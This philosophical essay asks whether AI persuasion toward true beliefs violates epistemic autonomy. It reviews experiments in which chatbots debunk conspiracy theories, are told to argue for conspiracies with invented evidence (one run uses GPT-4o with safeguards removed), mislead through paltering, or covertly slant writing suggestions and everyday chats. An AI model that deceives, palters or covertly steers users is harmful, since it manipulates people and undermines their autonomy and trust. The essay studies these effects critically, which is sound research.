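# AI persuasion toward true beliefs and the autonomy of the person persuaded

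## What manipulation, rational persuasion and autonomy mean

Chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, can change what people believe. Their arguments have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and a writing assistant's suggestions can shift the opinions of the person typing, though this influence is harder to see. Much of the worry concerns falsehoods such as propaganda, scams and invented facts, but sometimes the persuasion replaces a false belief with a true one. Accurate persuasion means deliberately changing someone's belief to one that is true. Philosophers disagree about whether it can still violate that person's autonomy, roughly their standing to run their own mind.

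Persuading someone of a true belief can still undermine their autonomy, because people can reach true beliefs without using their own judgment, just as a juror can reach the right verdict by tossing a coin. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) make a similar point about decisions. They argue that a well-meaning manipulator who subtly gets someone to eat better and exercise makes that person healthier but still harms their process of deciding. They allow that a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm.

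### Five ways to change Ana's mind

Ana believes that NASA staged the Moon landings. An AI system brings her to the truth, in one of five ways:

- **(A) Open argument.** The chatbot's first message states that the aim is to change her mind. It then answers her evidence with reasons and sources that she can look up.
- **(B) Omission.** The argument is the same, but the chatbot's designers have made it leave out a true and misleading fact: NASA erased original Apollo 11 tapes.
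- **(C) Sentence completion.** Ana is writing about Apollo, and a text-completion tool keeps offering endings that treat the landings as real. She accepts many of them, and her opinion drifts.
- **(D) Flattery or shame.** The chatbot tells her that someone so clever must see through the hoax story, or that only fools believe it.
- **(E) The pill.** Something with the effect of a pill implants the belief directly and gives her no reasons at all.

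In 1969, engineers at three tracking stations recorded the lunar camera's raw signal on one-inch telemetry tapes as a backup, and also converted the feed into a format that American television could broadcast, according to NASA's *The Apollo 11 Telemetry Data Recordings* (republished by SpaceRef, 2009). The report concludes that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center later recalled the tapes from storage and either reused them during a shortage in the early 1980s or disposed of them. *NASA Erased First Moonwalk Tapes, But Restores Copies* suggests that they were probably erased. That fact is misleading on its own, because broadcast-quality copies of the footage survived and NASA restored them. Someone already suspicious of NASA may hear only that the agency destroyed the evidence.

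This example also shows that "accurate" is imprecise. It can describe the conclusion (astronauts landed on the Moon), each claim offered in support, or the selection of evidence, meaning whether what Ana hears fairly represents the available evidence. A message can be accurate in one of these senses but not in another. A chatbot can support a true conclusion with an invented citation, or combine true statements to create a false impression, which is called paltering. In the omission case (B), the conclusion and every supporting claim are true, so the only possible complaint is about the selection of evidence.

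*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes "rational manipulation", in which a persuader believes a thesis is true and rationally justifiable, knows of correct information that the listener might take as important evidence against it, and deliberately withholds that information for fear that it would mislead. Breakey argues that this can be wrong because it disrespects the listener's consent and autonomy, although much depends on context and on what each side expects of the other.

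### Epistemic autonomy

Personal autonomy means directing one's own life. Epistemic autonomy applies the same idea to belief and inquiry, and philosophers have used the term in at least three ways.

The strictest account of epistemic autonomy equates it with self-reliance. Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction* to the puzzles of epistemic autonomy quotes Elizabeth Fricker's description of a person who "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties. Fricker thinks that any being like us who tried this would be paranoid, cognitively lacking or deeply incoherent. John Hardwig adds that a person who pursued it on every subject would end up with crude, untested and therefore irrational beliefs. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy* project points out that we go to a doctor when we are ill and to a mechanic when the car breaks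 down because they know more than we do.

Ana cannot confirm the Moon landings herself. She has to take somebody's word about rocks, radio signals and photographs, and she presumably took somebody's word for the hoax as well. If relying on others were enough to destroy autonomy, open argument (A) and physics lessons would destroy it along with the pill, so this standard cannot distinguish good influence from bad. Some philosophers go further and treat dependence as part of autonomy. Levy argues in *Against Intellectual Autonomy* (2023) that when we are given testimony, thinking well consists in thinking with others and responding intelligently to what they say. Carter and Levy argue in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (October 2026) that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools and technology.

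A second tradition treats autonomy as responding to reasons. Sandy Goldberg's version, which Matheson and Lougheed quote, is fairly demanding. The autonomous person judges on the basis of reasons she possesses, appreciates their significance and could explain how they bear on the question. Thomas Scanlon's version is easier to meet. A person may rely on someone else's judgment if she is prepared to offer independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and to weigh it against contrary evidence. Ana would have to follow the argument about the photographs to meet Goldberg's standard, but she could meet Scanlon's without understanding the optics if she had good grounds for trusting the chatbot and watched for contrary evidence. There may be no sharp threshold. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* (Bracker and van Woudenberg, 2026) treats autonomy as a cluster of features that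 come in degrees, including figuring things out oneself and trusting others with good reason.

The remaining sense of autonomy is authority over one's own inquiry, including which questions to take up, how to pursue them and whom to consult. Kawall (2024), in *Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives*, counts the choice of topics and methods as part of autonomy. A person can respond well to every reason she is given while someone else decides which reasons she gets. A judge does this to a jury by excluding prejudicial evidence, and the designers in the omission case (B) do it to Ana. Philosophers use the term "epistemic paternalism" for interfering with how another person forms beliefs, without consulting them, in order to make those beliefs more accurate.

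Epistemic autonomy, leaving aside self-reliance, is a person's standing and ability to govern their own beliefs by their own assessment of reasons. "Standing" covers authority over their inquiry, and "ability" covers responding to reasons. An influence can disrespect a person's authority over their inquiry without impairing their ability to respond to reasons.

### Rational persuasion

For Susser and colleagues, rational persuasion means trying to influence someone by offering reasons that the person can think about and evaluate. Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas have a more exact definition, which McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, adopts as a starting point. A persuader rationally persuades someone to adopt an attitude when

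1. the persuader brings it about that the person adopts it,
2. the persuader does so only by giving the person reasons for it,
3. the person adopts it on the basis of recognising some of those reasons, and
4. the persuader intends all of this.

The word "only" rules out shaming Ana (D), even if good arguments accompany the shame. Actual conversations often mix the two. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also body-shames the client. They concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice.

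The third condition concerns the listener. McKenna notes that a message full of arguments may succeed for some other reason, such as fitting the recipient's political values. So a transcript of a chatbot giving Ana excellent reasons is not enough to show that those reasons changed her mind.

The fourth raises the question of whether language models have intentions, which is controversial, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) explains. Ana's cases don't depend on the answer, because we can assume that in each one a person or company set up the system to change her belief, and their intention is enough.

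The definition doesn't require the persuader to select reasons and evidence fairly. McKenna imagines a philosopher who claims to be setting out the facts without spin but gives a heavily slanted summary of the arguments for and against a favoured view. This philosopher may well count as engaging in rational persuasion but, in McKenna's judgment, is still clearly being manipulative. Jones and Bergen likewise see no clear line between the rational and the manipulative when someone uses facts selectively. It is safer to define rational persuasion as changing a belief by offering reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject, and to treat the fairness of the selection as a separate question.

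### Manipulation

Manipulation is influencing someone by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or hiding how the influence works. Philosophers disagree about which of these is essential, and the disagreement becomes clear in cases where someone is persuaded of something true.

Susser and colleagues treat hiddenness as the mark of manipulation. On their account, manipulating people means deliberately and covertly steering their decisions by finding and exploiting weak points in how they decide. An influence is covert when its target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Rational persuasion, by contrast, is open. This account fits sentence completion (C) well, at least if Ana never notices the slant in the suggestions, and it does not count open argument (A) as manipulation. It has more trouble with shame. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The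 Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging look like manipulation, though their targets usually know exactly what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that the open guilt trip is probably a failed attempt at hidden influence, and that once people recognise an influence they can take account of it in deciding. That seems too optimistic about shame, which can hurt just as much when people expect it.

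Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason, whereas rational persuasion engages it. The pill (E) bypasses reason entirely, as would subliminal advertising if it worked the way people imagine. Taken literally, though, this definition is far too narrow, because it excludes guilt trips and exaggerated promises, which give people something to deliberate about. Widening it to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad, because it then includes graphic warnings about smoking and, in another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, dressing up for a job interview. One solution is Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction, which El-Sayed and colleagues use, between influence that bypasses reason and influence that counters it by stirring up emotions the person is quite conscious of. Shaming Ana would counter her reason. The omission (B) does not obviously bypass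 or counter it, because she thinks the whole thing through, with one fact missing.

Robert Noggle looks instead at the states of mind that a manipulator tries to produce. In a 1996 paper, he argued that beliefs, emotions and patterns of attention each have an ideal, and that manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of it. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant. In 2025 he widened this into a "Mistake Account", which also covers pressure. Someone who gives in to nagging, for example, makes the mistake of acting against their better judgment. Rational persuasion does not work by inducing mistakes.

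This theory is hard to apply to accurate persuasion because the belief Ana ends up with is not faulty, so any manipulation must lie in what led to it. With shame (D), the fault is easy to find, because the shame is out of proportion to the error. With the omission (B), it might be a false impression that she has heard the whole case. With the pill (E), a fault is hard to find, because Ana gains one true belief and makes no mistake. Unless the ideal for belief also requires a basis in evidence, Noggle's 1996 test does not count the pill as manipulation, though most people would surely say that somebody had done something to her.

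So whether a person is autonomous doesn't depend only on whether they are manipulated. Manipulation can also occur without reducing a person's autonomy overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into keeping her resolution seems to support her autonomy overall. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a direct reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs empirical evidence for it.

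### The argument against accurate persuasion

Here is the case against accurate persuasion by AI, in a form that does not depend on any one definition of manipulation:

1. A belief is autonomous only if it rests on the person's own assessment of reasons.
2. A persuasive AI replaces that assessment, either by choosing reasons that the person cannot check or by working unnoticed.
3. Truth does not repair this, as the pill (E) shows.
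4. Therefore accurate persuasion by AI violates autonomy.

The first two premises are in tension. If "own assessment" means unaided assessment, premise 1 restates the ideal of self-reliance and rules out learning from any expert. If it includes a person's assessment of whom to trust, as Scanlon would allow, premise 1 is plausible, but the first half of premise 2 becomes much weaker, because Ana may have good grounds for trusting a source whose reasons she cannot check one by one. A defender of the argument needs a reading on which both premises hold.

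Premise 2 is also partly an empirical claim about what happens in people's minds when an AI system changes their beliefs. The size of a belief change does not show whether manipulation occurred. For this reason, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) calls its measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy". Across its nine experiments with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was.

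Premise 3 is the most secure. J. Adam Carter even makes autonomy a condition of knowledge. According to Tweedt's review of *Autonomous Knowledge*, Carter holds that a belief counts as knowledge only if it came about through the subject and no external device compelled it. On that theory, the pill gives Ana a true belief about the Moon but no knowledge of it. Still, the pill example shows only that truth is not enough, not that open argument (A) resembles the pill. At least one large difference is that Ana can listen to an argument, find it weak and keep her earlier belief.

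The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. People often pick up beliefs without assessing them, from their families or from half-heard radio, and usually nobody has violated their autonomy. To get from "Ana's belief is not autonomous" to "someone violated her autonomy", the argument needs a further premise about what other people may do to her beliefs without asking her.

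## Changing beliefs with evidence: the conspiracy dialogues

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it meets, such as a need for certainty or control, which implies that evidence should do very little to change it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had never seen evidence specific enough to answer their own. They tested this with debunking dialogues, conversations in which an AI argues against a false belief by answering the evidence the person has given for it. Belief fell after these dialogues, but it is harder to establish that reasons caused the change, as rational persuasion requires.

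### The 2024 experiments

The American participants first described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers dropped anyone who rated it below 50 and randomly assigned about 60% of the rest to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. They gave the model the person's theory, reasons and rating, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person to stop believing the theory. The other participants talked to the same model about American healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Every conversation ran for three rounds and took about eight minutes on average, and then everyone rated the sentence again.

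Belief in the theory fell by about 20% among the people who had discussed it, for example from 80 to 64, so a typical participant became less sure of the theory but was still inclined to believe it. The researchers contacted participants in the first of their two studies again after ten days and after two months, and the reduction had lasted. They took this as a sign that people had thought the arguments through, since psychologists associate superficial persuasion with short-lived effects. This is weak evidence on its own, because many people keep beliefs for decades that they picked up without thinking.

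The paper's original figures needed correcting. *Science*, which published it, issued an expression of concern in June 2026, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The manuscript and the published analysis had applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and a code-merging error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The authors told the journal that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September 2026 they added corrected files to the public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The screened samples are now 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and the primary analyses include 2,044 people who rated their belief both before and after. The 20% reduction and its persistence at two months still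 hold. The results also have some independent support. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced them in two experiments at Dartmouth College.

The researchers told participants that they were talking to an AI. The paper does not report that anyone told them what the AI was trying to do, so the experiment was less open than the argument in Ana's case (A), where the chatbot announces its aim. Most participants presumably worked out the AI's aim when its first reply disputed their evidence.

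The instructions also did not mention accuracy. A professional fact-checker hired by the researchers assessed all 128 claims in a set of representative conversations and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. The individual claims were very accurate, but this check does not show whether GPT-4 Turbo left out true facts that favoured the conspiracy.

A few participants named conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's Cold War programme of mind-control experiments. GPT-4 Turbo was also instructed to argue against these, so they could show whether the method works only against falsehoods. In the 2024 analysis, belief in the true theories rose by 6.5 points relative to the controls, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The paper reported a significant difference between this result and the effect on the other theories, but the true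 ones made up only 1.2% of cases, roughly twenty people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand listed it as an open question whether AI persuades people of truths more easily than of falsehoods.

People who trusted generative AI more changed their minds more, as did people who trusted institutions more. They may have been deferring to a machine or sensibly giving more weight to a source they thought reliable. Separating these explanations takes experiments that change one part of the conversation at a time.

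### Taking the conversation apart

The same three researchers tested eight versions of the dialogue with 1,297 participants in *Just the facts* (2025). In one version, they told people that the AI aimed to change their minds. In others, they asked people to debate the AI, had the AI keep its explanations short, or had it offer facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect persisted in all of these versions and disappeared only when they instructed the AI to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

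The disclosure result matters for accounts that treat hiddenness as the mark of manipulation, such as that of Susser and colleagues. They could object if the dialogues worked only on people who did not know what was happening, but the dialogues also work on people who do know. The version without counterevidence matters even more, because it kept the AI, the attention and the attempt to persuade, and removed only the evidence that a rational persuader has to supply.

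Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Dialogues that fact-checked each person's own claim reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. McKenna worried about messages that succeed by fitting the recipient's politics, but in this study, dialogues also tailored to the person's values had no detectable advantage over those tailored only to information.

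Perhaps people defer to AI because they imagine it to be neutral or all-knowing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this on 955 people by describing the same AI to some as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. They also varied whether it used a human-like conversational tone. Belief fell by similar amounts in every condition. So the effect doesn't depend on any special awe of machines, although "expert" is also a label that invites deference, and an experiment that introduced the AI as a talkative stranger would have been a harder test. (The participants who heard that they were talking to a human were, of course, deceived about that, however good the arguments were.)

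Other evidence in *Just the facts* supports the same conclusion. Of the persuasive strategies the researchers analysed, only the reasoning-based ones significantly accounted for the change in belief. People who said the AI had persuaded them mostly credited its evidence, and people who scored higher on open-minded thinking changed their beliefs more. These findings deserve less weight than the experimental comparisons, because the researchers did not assign the strategies at random and people are not always right about why they changed their minds.

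In the 2024 experiments, people who argued with the AI about one conspiracy theory also became less confident in unrelated ones. Facts about the Kennedy assassination are not reasons to think that astronauts landed on the Moon, so on a strict reading of Mitchell and Douglas's third condition, this extra change was not rational persuasion. A more charitable explanation is that people learned that a seemingly impressive anomaly can have an ordinary cause, and reasonably applied that lesson to other theories. However, a general drift towards the AI's outlook would produce the same results.

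Even so, these experiments are fairly strong evidence that debunking dialogues are rational persuasion. The effect depends on the AI presenting evidence, and people who know the AI's aim still respond to it. But the experiments don't show that the evidence has to be accurate. Every version that worked contained counterevidence from a model that mostly told the truth, so the studies can't separate the effect of accurate evidence from the effect of claims that only sound like it.

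### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, separated the two in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. This time each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. Consent forms warned that the study might contain inaccurate information, and everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy received a correction afterwards.

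| Experiment | AI argues against: fall in belief | AI argues for: rise in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 points | 13.6 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 points | 4.6 points |

In the first two experiments, the AI moved people about as far towards the conspiracy as away from it, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Participants' own judgments of the arguments did not protect them, since in both experiments people who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the arguments as stronger than did people who heard the case against, and rated the AI as about equally unbiased. In the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, ratings favoured the debunking side, so the apparent preference for the worse arguments may not be robust.

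The third experiment no longer allowed the AI to invent evidence and instructed it to use accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left the debunking effect intact. Part of the cut came from the AI failing to promote the conspiracy in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the conspiracy, it kept 64% of the unconstrained version's effect, with few outright falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, an AI under the same instruction could tell Ana that NASA erased original Apollo 11 tapes and say nothing more.

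The fourth experiment used newer models with their ordinary safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all shifted belief substantially in both directions. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracies it was asked to promote, and belief fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear the case in favour.

Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a conspiracy moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, people wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking made them much less willing to share posts supporting the conspiracy, while arguing for the conspiracy had little effect on what they would share, perhaps because people hold a claim to a higher standard before they endorse it publicly. Corrections also worked, and in the first three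 experiments they left people who had heard the case for a conspiracy less convinced of it than they were before the first conversation. But the correction came from a second chatbot, after a written warning that the first had probably misled them, so people may have changed their minds partly because they deferred to the latest and better-recommended source.

### Reasons and the appearance of reasons

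Costello, Pelrine and colleagues conclude that these conversations persuade through claims that look like facts, because "people cannot audit veracity mid-conversation". In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, a typical conversation lasted under six minutes and contained about thirteen checkable claims that bore on the person's belief. That leaves less than half a minute to read, check and reply to each one. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can also counter conspiracy theories that are still emerging. Claims about new events must be even harder to check, because the listener has little settled information to compare them with.

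This seems to undo the earlier result. If invented evidence changes people's beliefs as readily as real evidence does, perhaps they were never responding to reasons, only to confident writing that includes names and dates.

That inference goes too far. A juror who believes a well-rehearsed liar may be reasoning perfectly well from what she has been given, and what has gone wrong is that somebody deceived her. Equal movement in both directions is what one would expect from people who weigh evidence sensibly and assume that the speaker is mostly honest. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the role of that assumption clear. Suppose Ana hears a convincing case against the hoax theory and can't check any of the claims in it. Then

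odds of a hoax afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of hearing such a case if there was a hoax ÷ chance of hearing it if there was not)

If she thinks the chatbot would make this case 90% of the time when there was no hoax and 30% of the time when there was one, the fraction is one third, and even odds should fall to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. If she thinks it would argue just as convincingly either way, the fraction is 1 and she should not change her belief at all. So how much she should change her belief depends on how much the chatbot's arguments depend on the truth. When the researchers allowed the AI to lie, its arguments depended mainly on random assignment.

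The trust findings are troubling because, in the 2026 experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more whichever side it argued. Their trust may have been reasonable, but it did not help them tell the honest conversation from the dishonest one. Trust can also rest on poor grounds. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Verification tools restored some of their scepticism. Boissin and colleagues found that a human-like tone had no significant effect on how far belief fell, so a friendly manner may raise trust without always making a chatbot more persuasive.

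A defender of the dialogues can reply that people rely on human testimony in the same way, since patients don't audit a doctor's claims during the appointment either. This rebuts the demand for complete self-reliance, but it gives Ana no reason to trust this particular chatbot. The doctor's licence, the penalties for malpractice and the possibility of a second opinion give the patient the kind of independent grounds that Scanlon's version of autonomy requires. Ana would need something comparable, such as a record of the system's accuracy or a published copy of its instructions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand mentioned disclosing the prompt and labelling sources as ways to encourage people to use such chatbots. Those measures would also help users decide whether to believe the chatbots' claims.

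*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, makes a more pessimistic argument. Its premises are that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. If both are right, the paper argues, the spread of persuasive AI-generated arguments will undermine our warrant for beliefs formed through argument. This is what epistemologists call an undercutting defeater, a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence but not a reason to think the conclusion false. If a thermometer reads warm and you learn that it is broken, you should stop relying on the reading, but you haven't learned that the room is cold. Likewise, if convincing arguments become just as easy to produce for falsehoods as for truths, finding an argument convincing will no longer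 be much of a reason to accept its conclusion.

On this argument, Ana might lack good grounds for her new belief even after an honest debunking dialogue in which every claim was true, if she knew that a similar chatbot could have talked her into the opposite. The 2026 experiments suggest that this danger can arise before persuasion becomes superhuman, since three of the four newer models could already argue effectively on either side. They also suggest that the danger isn't inevitable. When models were instructed to be accurate, they made a much weaker case for falsehood than against it, and GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for falsehood even without that instruction. A convincing argument from such a system is again some evidence for its conclusion, provided Ana can tell which system she is talking to.

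## Influence the user does not notice: opinionated writing assistants

An opinionated writing assistant is a text-completion tool whose suggestions favour one side of an issue. People in a debunking dialogue can at least tell that they are being argued with, but users of these tools get no such signal, because each suggestion looks like a guess at what they were about to write anyway. If people have to notice an influence to govern their own beliefs, these tools are a problem even when every suggestion is true.

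### The writing experiments

Earlier researchers had found that biased suggestions could affect film and restaurant reviews. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such suggestions could also change people's views on a public issue. In the experiment, 1,506 Americans were asked to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on the older OpenAI model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. For one assisted group, GPT-3 had hidden instructions to explain why social media was good, and for the other, why it was bad.

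Five hundred judges then labelled the opinions in the posts. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. GPT-3 had written some of that text, so the attitude survey that followed matters more. In that survey, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, which are modest shifts compared with how much people's answers ordinarily vary. The presence of an assistant can't by itself explain these shifts, because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions.

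Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed found its suggestions unbalanced.

Paid participants have a motive to save time by accepting whatever text appears, and the fastest writers' posts leaned furthest towards the assistant's side. But on average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant shifted the opinions in the posts by 0.38 among people who took less than 160 seconds and by 0.20 among people who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write the five sentences required. So saving time explains some of the effect on the writing but probably not all of it. This check is imperfect because participants chose how long to spend.

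The same research group, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that 2,582 people took part in two experiments. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in education, some with suggestions that favoured it. On a five-point scale, the assisted writers ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the unaided ones. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, in another group, had a weaker effect than the live suggestions.

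In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of unaided writers did not change. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others straight afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. About three-quarters of the assisted writers called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

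Warnings do sometimes work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty AI while classifying tissue samples. Perhaps they helped there because people can look at a tissue sample again. Someone who is unsure about fracking has mainly their own opinion to check, and the assistant may already have changed it.

### A small effect in ordinary use

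These experiments had people write about the chosen topic with a slanted tool. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence in more ordinary conditions. They gave 3,160 registered voters a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

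Eight weeks of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval that just touches zero. Other participants used the ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote, the difference was about 1 percentage point for the first group, compared with 21 for the group that had the open argument.

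Although the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create openings, 40% of the covert group never saw the covert argument about basic income. When the chatbot brought up basic income, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. A company that secretly had its chatbot slip political asides into everyday conversations would probably not change many minds.

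The user of a writing assistant has already chosen the topic and is forming a view on it, so the assistant can influence that view without waiting for the topic to come up. Another experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation, and it shows that covert influence isn't always negligible. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media more positively or to give a balanced appraisal. The positive slant shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, not far from the 2023 result on a very similar question, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

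Even a one-point shift, if real, means that 10,000 people in every million change their minds. But that number is a better measure of the harm done than of how wrong the influence was. A tenant whose landlord reads her letters and finds nothing of interest may have lost nothing, but she can still complain because the landlord had no business reading them. Ana would have the same kind of complaint against a company that secretly set up her software to steer her, even if her opinion barely moved. The size of the effect matters more for deciding how much effort to spend on preventing such influence. Users do seem to mind it a little, since people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

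### If the slant were towards the truth

Neither writing study tried to move people to a true belief. Whether the death penalty should be legal is largely a question of values, and on topics that did involve facts, such as genetically modified organisms, the researchers slanted the suggestions liberal or conservative. Jakesch and colleagues mention that such influence could counter harmful false beliefs, but they did not test this. They also chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, whereas Ana may be much surer that NASA staged the Moon landings. If sentence completion (C) did work on her, would it be acceptable because it leads her to the truth?

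The objection that Ana never weighs a reason is slightly too strong, because suggestions can contain reasons. In an example from Science News, the assistant completed a sentence with the claim that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Ana's assistant might mention the reflectors that astronauts left on the Moon, which observatories still use as targets for lasers. But reasons are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the list of arguments had a weaker one. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may have inferred their opinions from what they had written, adjusted their opinions to match it, or found one side's points easier to think of. In none of these cases would Ana be assessing whether astronauts landed on the Moon.

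She would also have drifted just as easily towards a falsehood. People in the conspiracy dialogues did so too when the AI could lie, but they may have been reasoning well from a source they took to be honest. That defence is weaker here, because people should trust a source less once they learn that it is slanted, and the warned participants moved just as far as the others. A good argument is still good when it comes from a biased source, but such a source also leaves out the arguments on the other side, and a warning ought to make people allow for that.

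One argument for the assistant is that every default favours some view. A completion tool has to suggest something, and one trained on ordinary text will mostly treat the Moon landings as real, even if nobody intended to persuade Ana. Making it give the hoax theory equal space would be a worse slant.

The philosopher Neil Levy, who also defends intellectual dependence, goes further in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019). He argues that nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that make one option more likely, can work by giving people reasons. For instance, when an employer enrols its staff in a pension by default, the staff can sensibly take this as a recommendation. Similarly, Ana could take a suggested ending as a sign of how a well-informed writer would continue, which is some evidence about what happened. The 2023 experiment gives this reading some support, because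 most participants thought the assistant was knowledgeable, and only 15% of those who disagreed with it thought it was not.

But Ana can treat the suggestion as a recommendation only if she recognises it as one. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Naaman describes co-writing as feeling like "I'm expressing my own thoughts with some aid". Someone who mistakes a suggestion for her own thought has no reason to ask how much to trust its source. The recommendation is also useful only if the suggestions depend on the facts. An assistant instructed to favour one side will favour it whatever happened in 1969. Its designers may have chosen that side on excellent evidence, but Ana can't know that if she doesn't know they chose a side.

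Levy's argument therefore works best for a tool that is right about Apollo because its makers tried to make it accurate about everything. Such a tool seems no more objectionable than an encyclopedia. The argument is much weaker for a company that picks out one of Ana's beliefs and uses her own sentences to change it. The company could easily have the tool put a note in the margin instead, saying that her claim conflicts with the evidence and linking to a source. That would be close to open argument (A), and she could read the note and reject it.

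### The disclosure criterion

A common test for cases like these treats an influence as suspect if it would stop working, or if the person would resent it, once they knew about it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, proposed a related rule that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. They took this rule from the philosopher John Rawls.

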